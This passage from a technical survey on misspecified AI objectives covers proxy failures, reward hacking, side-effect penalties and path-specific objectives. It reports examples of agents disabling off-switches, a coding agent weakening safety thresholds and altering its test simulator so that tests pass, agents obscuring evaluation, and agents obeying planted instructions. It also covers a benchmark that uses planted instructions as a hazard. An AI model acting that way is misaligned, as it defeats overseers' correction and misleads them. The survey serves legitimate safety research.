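This doesn't yet establish harm, since the lowest level of an attribute may be tolerable. The main theorem therefore concerns how low utility can go. It assumes that, for every utility level $u$, the set of states that satisfy $C(s) \leq 0$ and are worth at least $u$ is compact (closed and bounded), even when the lower bounds on attributes are ignored. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than $u$.

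Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to the following claim. For any level of utility, any incomplete proxy and any attribute the proxy omits, maximising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to that level or below if the attribute's lower bound is low enough.

Compactness is enough because it guarantees that, among the states worth at least $u$, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can lower the omitted attribute and raise one in the proxy, provided the lower bound leaves room. The new state has a higher proxy score than every state worth $u$ or more, so it must be worth less than $u$. An agent that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass that highest score and reach a state worth less than $u$.

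Diminishing returns make the condition plausible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the increase in cost:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, trade-offs that are worthwhile at first eventually stop being worthwhile. This falling sensitivity, together with some technical conditions, is enough for compactness.

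The proofs depend on the assumption that lowering any omitted attribute frees resources that can be used to increase the proxy. If well-being used no resources that could produce revenue, the recommender would have no incentive to reduce it. The proofs also require that the agent can find these trade-offs and keeps making them, however small the gain.

### Neth's objections

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. Suppose utility is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither can fall below 0, and the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \leq 20$. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a gain if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't guarantee that the designer ends up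 worse off than at the start.

The lower bound on beauty limits the damage in this example. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would lower it that far to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and utility would be −5.68.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a minimum, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth gives an example that passes the sum of happiness and beauty through an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1. This changes neither the ranking of states nor the agent's choice, but compactness no longer holds.

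Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance.** Some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Maximising the proxy drives all omitted attributes to their minimum. If Minimal Balance holds, the agent therefore misses the best state, and if Actual Balance holds, it eventually leaves the designer worse off than if it had done nothing.

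Both conditions hold if the ten units start with one in $x$ and nine in $y$, because that split is worth 4 and no split without $y$ is worth more than 3.16. If the agent instead starts with two units in $x$, one in $y$ and seven unused, the starting value is only 2.41, so Actual Balance fails and maximising the proxy increases the value.

The ideal proxy loss is the difference in value between the best state and the one the agent reaches, here 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31. A designer should give up at most this much value to measure value in full and maximise that instead of the proxy.

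Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it assumes that the result is worse than before once the agent has driven an attribute to its minimum. But it has a practical use. For each omitted attribute, the designer can ask whether any improvement in the proxy would make up for that attribute falling as far as it could. To answer, the designer only has to judge which states are better than the present one and doesn't need exact utilities.

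### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, one of which is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. If the proxy is the designer's utility with those attributes fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility.

Leaving attributes outside the proxy unchanged prevents harm but can also prevent improvement. If one unit is in $x$ and nine are in $y$, the agent can't move any of them, so value stays at 4. The agent can help only if some resources are unused or if it can make useful trade-offs among the attributes in the proxy. Attributes that nobody has listed are also hard to leave alone, a problem that impact penalties try to solve.

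The other remedy is to update the proxy. At regular intervals, the designer looks at the state of the world and either sends a new proxy or switches the agent off. Without further assumptions, the designer can rule out a loss only by switching the agent off immediately, because the agent might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as far as it needs to in order to increase the proxy.

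The designer should then put the attributes to which value is most sensitive in the proxy. With one unit in $x$ and nine in $y$, the sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.17, so the proxy should reward $x$. Moving one unit from $y$ to $x$ raises value from 4 to 4.24. The designer should stop the agent at five units each, where the sensitivities are equal. An agent that moves nine units between inspections will overshoot this point and reduce value to 3.16, so the guarantee holds only if the agent moves slowly compared with how fast the designer reacts.

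Combining the remedies can lead to the best state if utility is concave and the cost is convex. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the rest fixed. In the recommender example, the agent could first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. It could then trade well-being for engagement quality, which raises utility to 20.

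Neth objects that this requires the designer to measure every attribute and its sensitivity. The recommender's second step works only if the proxy includes well-being, which the designers left out because they couldn't easily measure it. If they could measure everything, they would have little need for a proxy.

People who write contracts face a similar difficulty. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that they often leave a contract incomplete and plan to renegotiate it when they know more, or expect a third party with better information to fill the gaps. Updating a proxy resembles planned renegotiation, but it works only if the agent accepts the new proxy.

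### Incentives for several tasks

Economists studied competition between measured and unmeasured tasks long before AI researchers did. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics feared that they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to concentrate on what the tests covered.

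In the model, the teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the benefits to the school of a little more effort on each. Let $C_{12}$ be the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ the amount by which effort on thinking skills raises its own marginal cost. If the test is perfectly accurate and the teacher puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate of bonus for basic skills is

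$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2 \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

The fraction is the amount of effort on thinking skills that each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces. Suppose $B_1$ is 3 and $B_2$ is 4. If the tasks don't interact, the best rate is 3. If each unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking skills, the best rate falls to 1. If the tasks complement each other, so that each unit on basic skills makes another half unit on thinking skills worthwhile, the best rate rises to 5. So a proxy that omits a task can be better or worse than it looks, depending on how the tasks interact.

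In some cases the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure when a builder finishes but not the builder's attention to detail, and the work is worthless without some of that attention. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible balance. Any bonus for speed would lead the builder to neglect detail entirely, so a fixed wage is best even if the builder is indifferent to risk. They also describe a related model by the economist George Baker, in which imperfect measures of performance lead workers to misdirect their effort, and employers do best with weaker incentives.

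Weak incentives work for people because people have other motives, including some willingness to do a job properly without extra pay. An agent whose only objective is the proxy has no such motives. In the ten-unit example, halving the reward for $x$ would not change the agent's choice, because $x = 10$ would still maximise half of $\sqrt{x}$.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies carry over more easily. An employer can give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, so that a bonus for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the unmeasured ones. In the ten-unit example, this would mean giving the agent control of five units and reserving the rest for $y$. An employer can also restrict competing activities when it is hard to reward the work that matters.

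### Reward models and limited effort

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask theory to AI systems trained with reward models, which score a system's outputs. The paper assumes that quality has many dimensions, evaluation covers only some of them, the system responds to evaluation, and the system has limited effort to divide among the dimensions.

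Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent, the system also gives some weight to what the designer wants. Let $w_i$ be the designer's weight on dimension $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation. The system acts as if its weights were

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i, \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not,} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which evaluation drives its behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that such a system never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the designer's best allocation would, and that overall quality is below the best attainable.

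In the ten-unit example, let all weights be 1 and let the evaluation cover only $x$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the system chooses 8 and 2, for a value of 4.24. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, it chooses 9.9 and 0.1, for a value of 3.46. Maximising the proxy alone would give 3.16, which is 1.31 below the best split. The system avoids about four fifths of that loss when $\lambda$ is 0.5, but less than a quarter when $\lambda$ is 0.9.

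The result again depends on the shared budget. If each dimension had its own supply of effort, the system would use the full supply for every dimension with a positive weight. The comparison is also with the best possible outcome, not with the starting point. With a budget of 40 units and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the system would put 32 into $x$ and 8 into $y$. That is less than the ideal 20 for $y$, but four times what $y$ received from a budget of 10.

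Wang and Huang propose the ratio $\tilde{w}_i / w_i$ as an index for predicting distortions before a system is deployed. For example, if human raters reward pleasing answers more than the designer does, and accurate answers less, the index predicts flattery. An index below 1 doesn't by itself imply neglect, because where effort goes depends on how the dimensions compare. Wang and Huang state that, when effort is equally productive in every dimension, a covered dimension will receive too little effort whenever its evaluation weight is below the designer's, but the two goods provide a counterexample. With an evaluation weight of 0.5 on $x$ and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the effective weights are 0.75 and 0.5, and $x$ receives 6.9 units instead of the ideal 5.

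The second main result concerns systems that use many tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, five tools create at least 15 dimensions, twenty create 210 and a hundred create 5,050. An evaluator that covers two dimensions per tool would cover 67 per cent of these with five tools, 19 per cent with twenty and 4 per cent with a hundred. Coverage tends to zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

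A falling share of covered dimensions doesn't show how much value is lost, because many interactions may hardly matter. Effort on a covered dimension can also improve an uncovered one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept that such correlations weaken the effect.

The number of scores matters less than whether everything the designer values affects them in the right proportions. They also argue that a single overall score can't solve the problem because it provides only one dimension of feedback, but an agent that maximises the single number $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ chooses the best split.

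### Harm without a shared budget

Indifference can lead to harm even without competition for resources. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes no assumption about a budget. Its agent has an objective that depends only on the outcome, and it chooses among a vast number of possible outcomes, of which only a few may be good.

Marklund and colleagues measure catastrophe against two benchmarks. The first is the best value that a policy can achieve on average if it is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot with such a policy will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best average value from fully maximising an objective chosen in the same ignorance. They expect this value to be much lower, because a highly capable robot with an arbitrary objective might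 rearrange the world beyond recognition. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two benchmarks.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's true reward $r^*$ that a safe proxy $\hat{r}$ must contain:

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \geq \frac{1}{p}\, d_{KL}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger) \,\|\, \text{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\right).$$

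Here $\bar{V}$ and $\bar{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best uninformed objective. The term $d_{KL}$ measures, in bits, how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has an average probability, across possible environments, of being brought about by an agent that tries to, and $p$ is the largest of these averages.

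The factor $1/p$ arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each good outcome is attainable with probability one in a million, the designer must list about a million of them for the agent to be able to reach one on average.

Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the numbers. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, roughly the text of a short novel. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem depends on how much information it takes to find any acceptable outcome, which may be much less than it takes to describe a particular one in full.

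The strongest assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad provides no information about any other. Real designers, however, can exclude whole classes of outcomes with one rule. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into known groups whose members all have the same reward, so that $p$ becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance may be just as small, but their argument assumes that either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. If the agent could usually reach at least one member of a broad good group, the requirement would be much lower.

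The theorems also assume that the designer's preferences are independent of what the agent can attain, that the agent knows its environment and fully maximises the proxy, and that the proxy never changes. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could correct either fault after noticing it, but couldn't list all such faults in advance.

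### Agents with limited optimising power

Most of these results describe what happens when optimisation is complete, but real agents stop earlier. In the ten-unit example, an agent that starts with one unit in $x$ and stops at eight leaves the designer better off, raising the value from 4 to 4.24. But an agent with limited power can still do harm. If the units start evenly split, moving just one to $x$ lowers the value slightly, from 4.47 to 4.45.

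Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result that they call Goldilocks' Law. They add a penalty that keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies, and show that some proxy then gives better results than those policies if optimisation is weak enough. The proxy can contain arbitrarily little information about the designer's preferences. The only other condition is that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

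The proof uses a proxy that is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise, and shows that the first slight increase in optimisation helps on average. It doesn't show that a given real proxy has this property, or how much the designer can safely optimise.

Neth suggests stopping whenever things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. To do this, the designer needs to know only whether value is rising or falling. But the effects of optimisation may be delayed, and value may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. Other influences may also keep an omitted attribute above its minimum, as when a site's moderators repair some of the damage to its community, which makes the agent's contribution even harder to identify.

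More capable agents could make monitoring less reliable. Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent will gain more from making its work hard to evaluate than from improving it. They have only a partial argument for this. If they are right, giving the agent more resources could make the outcome worse for the designer, even though the same objective worked well for a weaker agent.

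## Adding a penalty for side effects

An agent disregards a side effect because no causal path leads from it to the agent's utility. The most direct fix is to add such a path by subtracting a penalty from utility whenever the agent changes the side-effect variable. The designer must then distinguish the agent's changes from those that would have happened anyway. Designers usually choose a baseline, such as a harmless default policy, and compare the actual outcome with the outcome under that baseline.

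### A penalty on agitation

Carey draws this comparison as a twin graph, which shows two versions of the world side by side. In the actual world, the recommender chooses the posts, which influence the user's opinions. In the baseline world, the same user sees inert posts. The user's original opinions have arrows into both worlds. The resulting opinions in each world have arrows into another node, the impact measure, whose value is the distance between the two sets of opinions. The agent's utility falls as that distance grows.

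In the variant of the recommender where agitation doesn't affect clicks, suppose the baseline is plain posts and the penalty is a weight λ times the rise in the probability of agitation. Plain posts cause no rise, so their utility stays at 4. Heated posts raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, so their utility is 6 − 0.5λ. The recommender therefore shows plain posts if λ exceeds 4. In the original case, where agitation adds clicks, plain posts have a utility of 4.5, so any weight above 3 is enough.

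The designer knows that less agitation is better, and could subtract 10 clicks for each agitated user without using a baseline. A baseline is more useful for variables such as political opinions, where the designer doesn't favour any particular value and only wants the recommender to leave them alone. But the penalty then has to compare each user's opinions in the two worlds, which raises the same measurement problem as an impact incentive. For agitation, a penalty on the share of users whose mood differs between the worlds would need a weight above 4 if that share is 50 per cent, but only about 3.4 if it is 58 per cent.

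As Carey points out, the new link creates an instrumental control incentive on agitation, the variable it protects. A path now runs from the posts through agitation and the penalty to utility. If λ is 5, for example, the recommender shows plain posts and has a utility of 4. If those posts left users as agitated as heated ones do, its utility would be 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. Without the penalty, agitation did not affect its utility.

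The agent therefore also has a reason to resist changes made by others. Suppose activists start publishing posts that look plain but raise the probability of agitation to 0.3, and filtering them out loses half a click per user. Without a penalty, the recommender leaves them in. With a λ of 5, leaving them in incurs a penalty of 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the recommender filters them out. Carey considers this an advantage if the designer knows how the variable ought to behave, for instance if the site wants to stop political campaigners from drawing users into extremism. It is a drawback if users should be free to discover new interests. In the slides for *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) summarise an impact measure as "(Try to) avoid change" and the alternative, a path-specific objective, as "Don't try to change".

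### Relative reachability

The penalty on agitation works only because the designer thought of agitation. Researchers have looked for general penalties that would also cover effects nobody has listed. They compare the task to the frame problem in classical AI, the difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward at each step of

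$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the whole environment after the action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the deviation between them and $\beta$ is the penalty weight.

One possible measure of side effects is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. Once an agent has broken an egg to make an omelette, the penalty gives it no further reason to avoid breaking the vases.

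Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is the highest expected value of $\gamma^N$ that any policy can achieve, where $N$ is the number of steps the journey takes and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. The measure is the average loss of reachability over the set $S$ of all states:

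$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0).$$

Suppose a room has two vases, which can be broken but not mended, so it has four possible states. With $\gamma$ equal to 1, all four are reachable while both vases are intact, two after one vase is broken, and one after both are broken. Breaking one vase therefore gives a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both gives 0.75. The simpler measure gives a penalty of 1 in either case.

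Krakovna and colleagues tested this difference in a gridworld, a grid where an agent moves one square at a time. A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to one side. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The agent pushed the box into the corner under the simpler measure, whichever baseline the researchers used, but took the longer route under relative reachability.

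### Interference and offsetting

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent any irreversible change, even one it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In their example, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent this. A recommender with this baseline would try to reverse an interest that a user had picked up from a friend.

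The inaction baseline avoids interference by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But this baseline leads to a different problem, called offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore saves the vase, collects the reward, and puts it back on the belt.

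Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that the intended behaviour earned 1 and the harmful behaviour 0. Agents penalised using relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi restaurant with the starting-state baseline, and those penalised using its discounted version scored 0 in the vase environment with the inaction baseline. Agents without a penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 in these environments, respectively, so in both cases the penalty caused the harm.

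A third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by undoing a rescue. Relative reachability with this baseline did well in the sushi, vase and box environments. However, the comparison can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact after one step, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The penalty must therefore include a forecast of what will happen if the agent does nothing further, which requires a model of the environment.

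### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability requires the agent to compare every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small environments. Attainable utility preservation replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals, and penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the agent's reward as

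$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most that the agent could earn on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is doing nothing. The designer hopes that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, once someone has worked out what that is.

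The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If an operator is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch increases its abilities relative to that baseline. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also obstruct desirable changes.

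Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
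| Same, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Same, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Same, penalty on losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Same, without a forecast | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The version without a forecast failed because the agent could still disable the switch one step later, so disabling it now appeared to change very little. If the discount factor were 0.996 and staying on were the only auxiliary goal, the penalty for disabling the switch would be 1 without a forecast, but 250 if disabling it were compared with being shut down. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalised gains. The results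 therefore support those two design choices more than they support using auxiliary goals instead of states.

*SafeLife 1.0*, which Wainwright and Eckersley published in 2019, is a harder test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread according to simple rules. Wainwright and Eckersley cautioned that both methods needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then trained agents in SafeLife to build or remove certain patterns, and measured how much the agents disturbed green cells that did not affect the task reward. Their method used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration.

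On the easiest building task, the penalised agent caused 28 per cent as many side effects as an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. The figure was 63 per cent on a version with more green cells and about 75 per cent on a removal task. On a building task where new cells appeared at random, it was 39 per cent, and the penalised agent also earned 11 per cent more reward. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state often protected the green cells better in the static tasks, but the agent trained with it usually earned no reward in the random one.

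These results depended on the number of auxiliary goals and the penalty weight in ways that nobody could fully explain. More auxiliary goals had helped in the small gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight goals did worse than one. Raising the penalty weight from its default of 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

### Future tasks

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation began as intuitive measures. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to derive one from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. A broken vase, for example, rules out any later task of putting flowers in it. Their agent receives an extra reward for leaving possible future tasks achievable:

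$$r_{aux}(s_T) = \beta D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N_i(s_T)}].$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $N_i(s_T)$ is the number of steps needed to complete it from the current state. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. In the experiments, each future task was to reach a particular state, and all states were equally likely to be the goal.

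This reward alone leads to interference, because once someone eats the sushi, every later task involving it is impossible. Krakovna and colleagues define an interference incentive as present when, with no task to do, some policy earns more extra reward than the baseline policy. To remove this incentive, they replace $N_i(s_T)$ with the larger of $N_i(s_T)$ and $N_i(s'_T)$, where $s'_T$ is the state the baseline policy would have reached by then.

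Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a task would take three steps from the baseline state. The agent receives 0.73 for that task if it could also do it in three steps or fewer, and 0.35 if it would need ten. It gains nothing by making the task easier than it is from the baseline state. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, tasks involving the sushi add no reward, whatever the agent does. In a deterministic environment, the agent therefore cannot receive more in any other state than in the baseline state, so it has no interference incentive. In such an environment, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

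The table shows the average number of times per episode that agents interfered or caused a side effect. In the last two environments, agents collect two or three coins and can trap boxes against walls on the way. A reversibility reward is a reward for being able to return to the starting state.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
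| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The proof doesn't extend to environments with chance events. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who enters a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person would knock over the vase, but should protect it the rest of the time. It therefore has to compare its effects with what would have happened on that occasion, as a twin graph does by holding the exogenous factors fixed. They don't know how an agent could do this outside a simulator.

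The method also measures inaction from the start of the episode, so the agent again has a reason to offset its effects. Krakovna and colleagues now argue that some offsetting is desirable. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the agent has no reason to close it. With the inaction baseline, closing the door reduces the penalty. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted under the name Vika (2020), gives a similar example of a car that accelerates towards a red light and then has no incentive to brake.

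Undoing an effect is bad if the effect was the purpose of the task and good if it was incidental, but none of these baselines distinguishes the two cases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to make the distinction. If an agent earns a reward for every moment the vase is intact, instead of one reward for rescuing it, the agent would lose reward by putting the vase back on the belt.

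Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to preventing offsetting by continuing to reward the agent after it finishes its task. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real harm. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

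### Side effects of language-model agents

Newer studies of side effects mostly concern language-model agents, which can send messages, edit files and make payments. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that safety benchmarks for such agents grew from two early ones in 2023 to a broad but fragmented field by early 2026. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents email accounts, storage and system tools on an isolated server. Some agents followed instructions from people other than their owners, which led to unintended access, and some consumed computing resources without limit.

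Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, ran 16 models on everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. They compared each task in its original environment with the same task after adding up to four hazards:

- a message from someone other than the user asking for a change to the task;
- a record containing planted instructions;
- text suggesting a change in an app that the task doesn't involve;
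- an error that leaves it unclear whether an action went through.

With all the hazards present, the average success rate fell from 69.5 to 31.3 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 96.6 to 56.0 per cent. Messages from other people lowered success rates the most on average, so much of the decline reflects confusion about whom to obey. A penalty on side effects would not necessarily fix that confusion.

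Their grading also shows how to define a side effect without measuring distance between states. For each task, they work out which apps it requires. Reading data in any other app is acceptable, but trying to change something there counts as a violation. They record irreversible effects outside the task separately. This method is easy to check, but it only works where someone can say in advance what the task requires.

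*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a side-effect penalty to these agents too. It adapts attainable utility preservation by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, and it adjusts the penalty weight as harms occur.

### What the designer still has to specify

A general penalty means the designer doesn't have to list every variable worth protecting, but the designer still has to choose a baseline, a measure of deviation from it and a weight for the penalty. Each choice can require much of the knowledge that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

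Doing nothing is a safe baseline for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. With a stepwise baseline, the agent also isn't penalized for harm that a crash would have caused anyway. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' first paper, a car on a winding road wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee on its seats, because a crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to specify it for that task.

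The deviation measure determines which changes count as large. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, although people care far more about some states than others. It also protects options rather than welfare. If agitated users calm down overnight, agitation puts no state permanently out of reach, so the undiscounted measure would not penalize heated posts. In the discussion of Krakovna's post, Turner acknowledges a related limit of attainable utility preservation. Breaking a vase on the other side of the planet incurs no penalty because it does not affect what the agent itself could achieve. Turner also thinks that distinguishing harm to cats from harm to pigeons requires information about what people value. Krakovna suggests that agents might learn some of this by observing how people have arranged the world.

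Penalising change also makes most sense if the world is already arranged as people want it. Lindner and colleagues stress that side effects can be neutral or beneficial, and a penalty based only on the size of a change treats these like harm. The problem is worse in chaotic environments. For example, almost any action eventually changes the weather. A more capable agent can foresee more of these changes, so a penalty weight large enough to prevent serious damage might stop it from acting at all.

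The recommender needs a weight above 4 because heated posts earn two more clicks and raise the probability of agitation by 0.5. A designer who doesn't know these numbers has to find the weight by trial. In their first set of experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight that gave the best score on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences, which is available in a gridworld but not in practice. For future tasks, they used the largest weight that still let the agent complete its task. This method requires no measure of harm, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining harm is acceptable. In the variant, a designer who insisted on six clicks per user could not set the weight above 4, so the recommender would keep showing heated posts.

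## Objectives that ignore chosen causal paths

A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths. It scores each action as if it had no influence on a particular variable, which removes the agent's reason to manage that variable, whereas a penalty would give it one. It is meant for variables, such as people's political opinions, that a designer can neither sensibly reward nor safely leave to an optimiser.

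### Delicate variables

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. A subtle variable is one that is hard to write a reward for. A manipulable variable is one that deliberate influence can easily harm. They give several reasons why a variable might be subtle:

- There may be no proper ranking of its values, or it may be unethical to write one down, as with political views.
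- A ranking may exist that the designers can't describe accurately.
- The agent may be able to disable the reward that protects the variable. A reward function that punishes tampering is no help once the agent has rewritten it.
- The law may forbid the reward. A trading system that deliberately moves a market price may be committing market manipulation.
- The designers may want to leave the variable to someone else, much as judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

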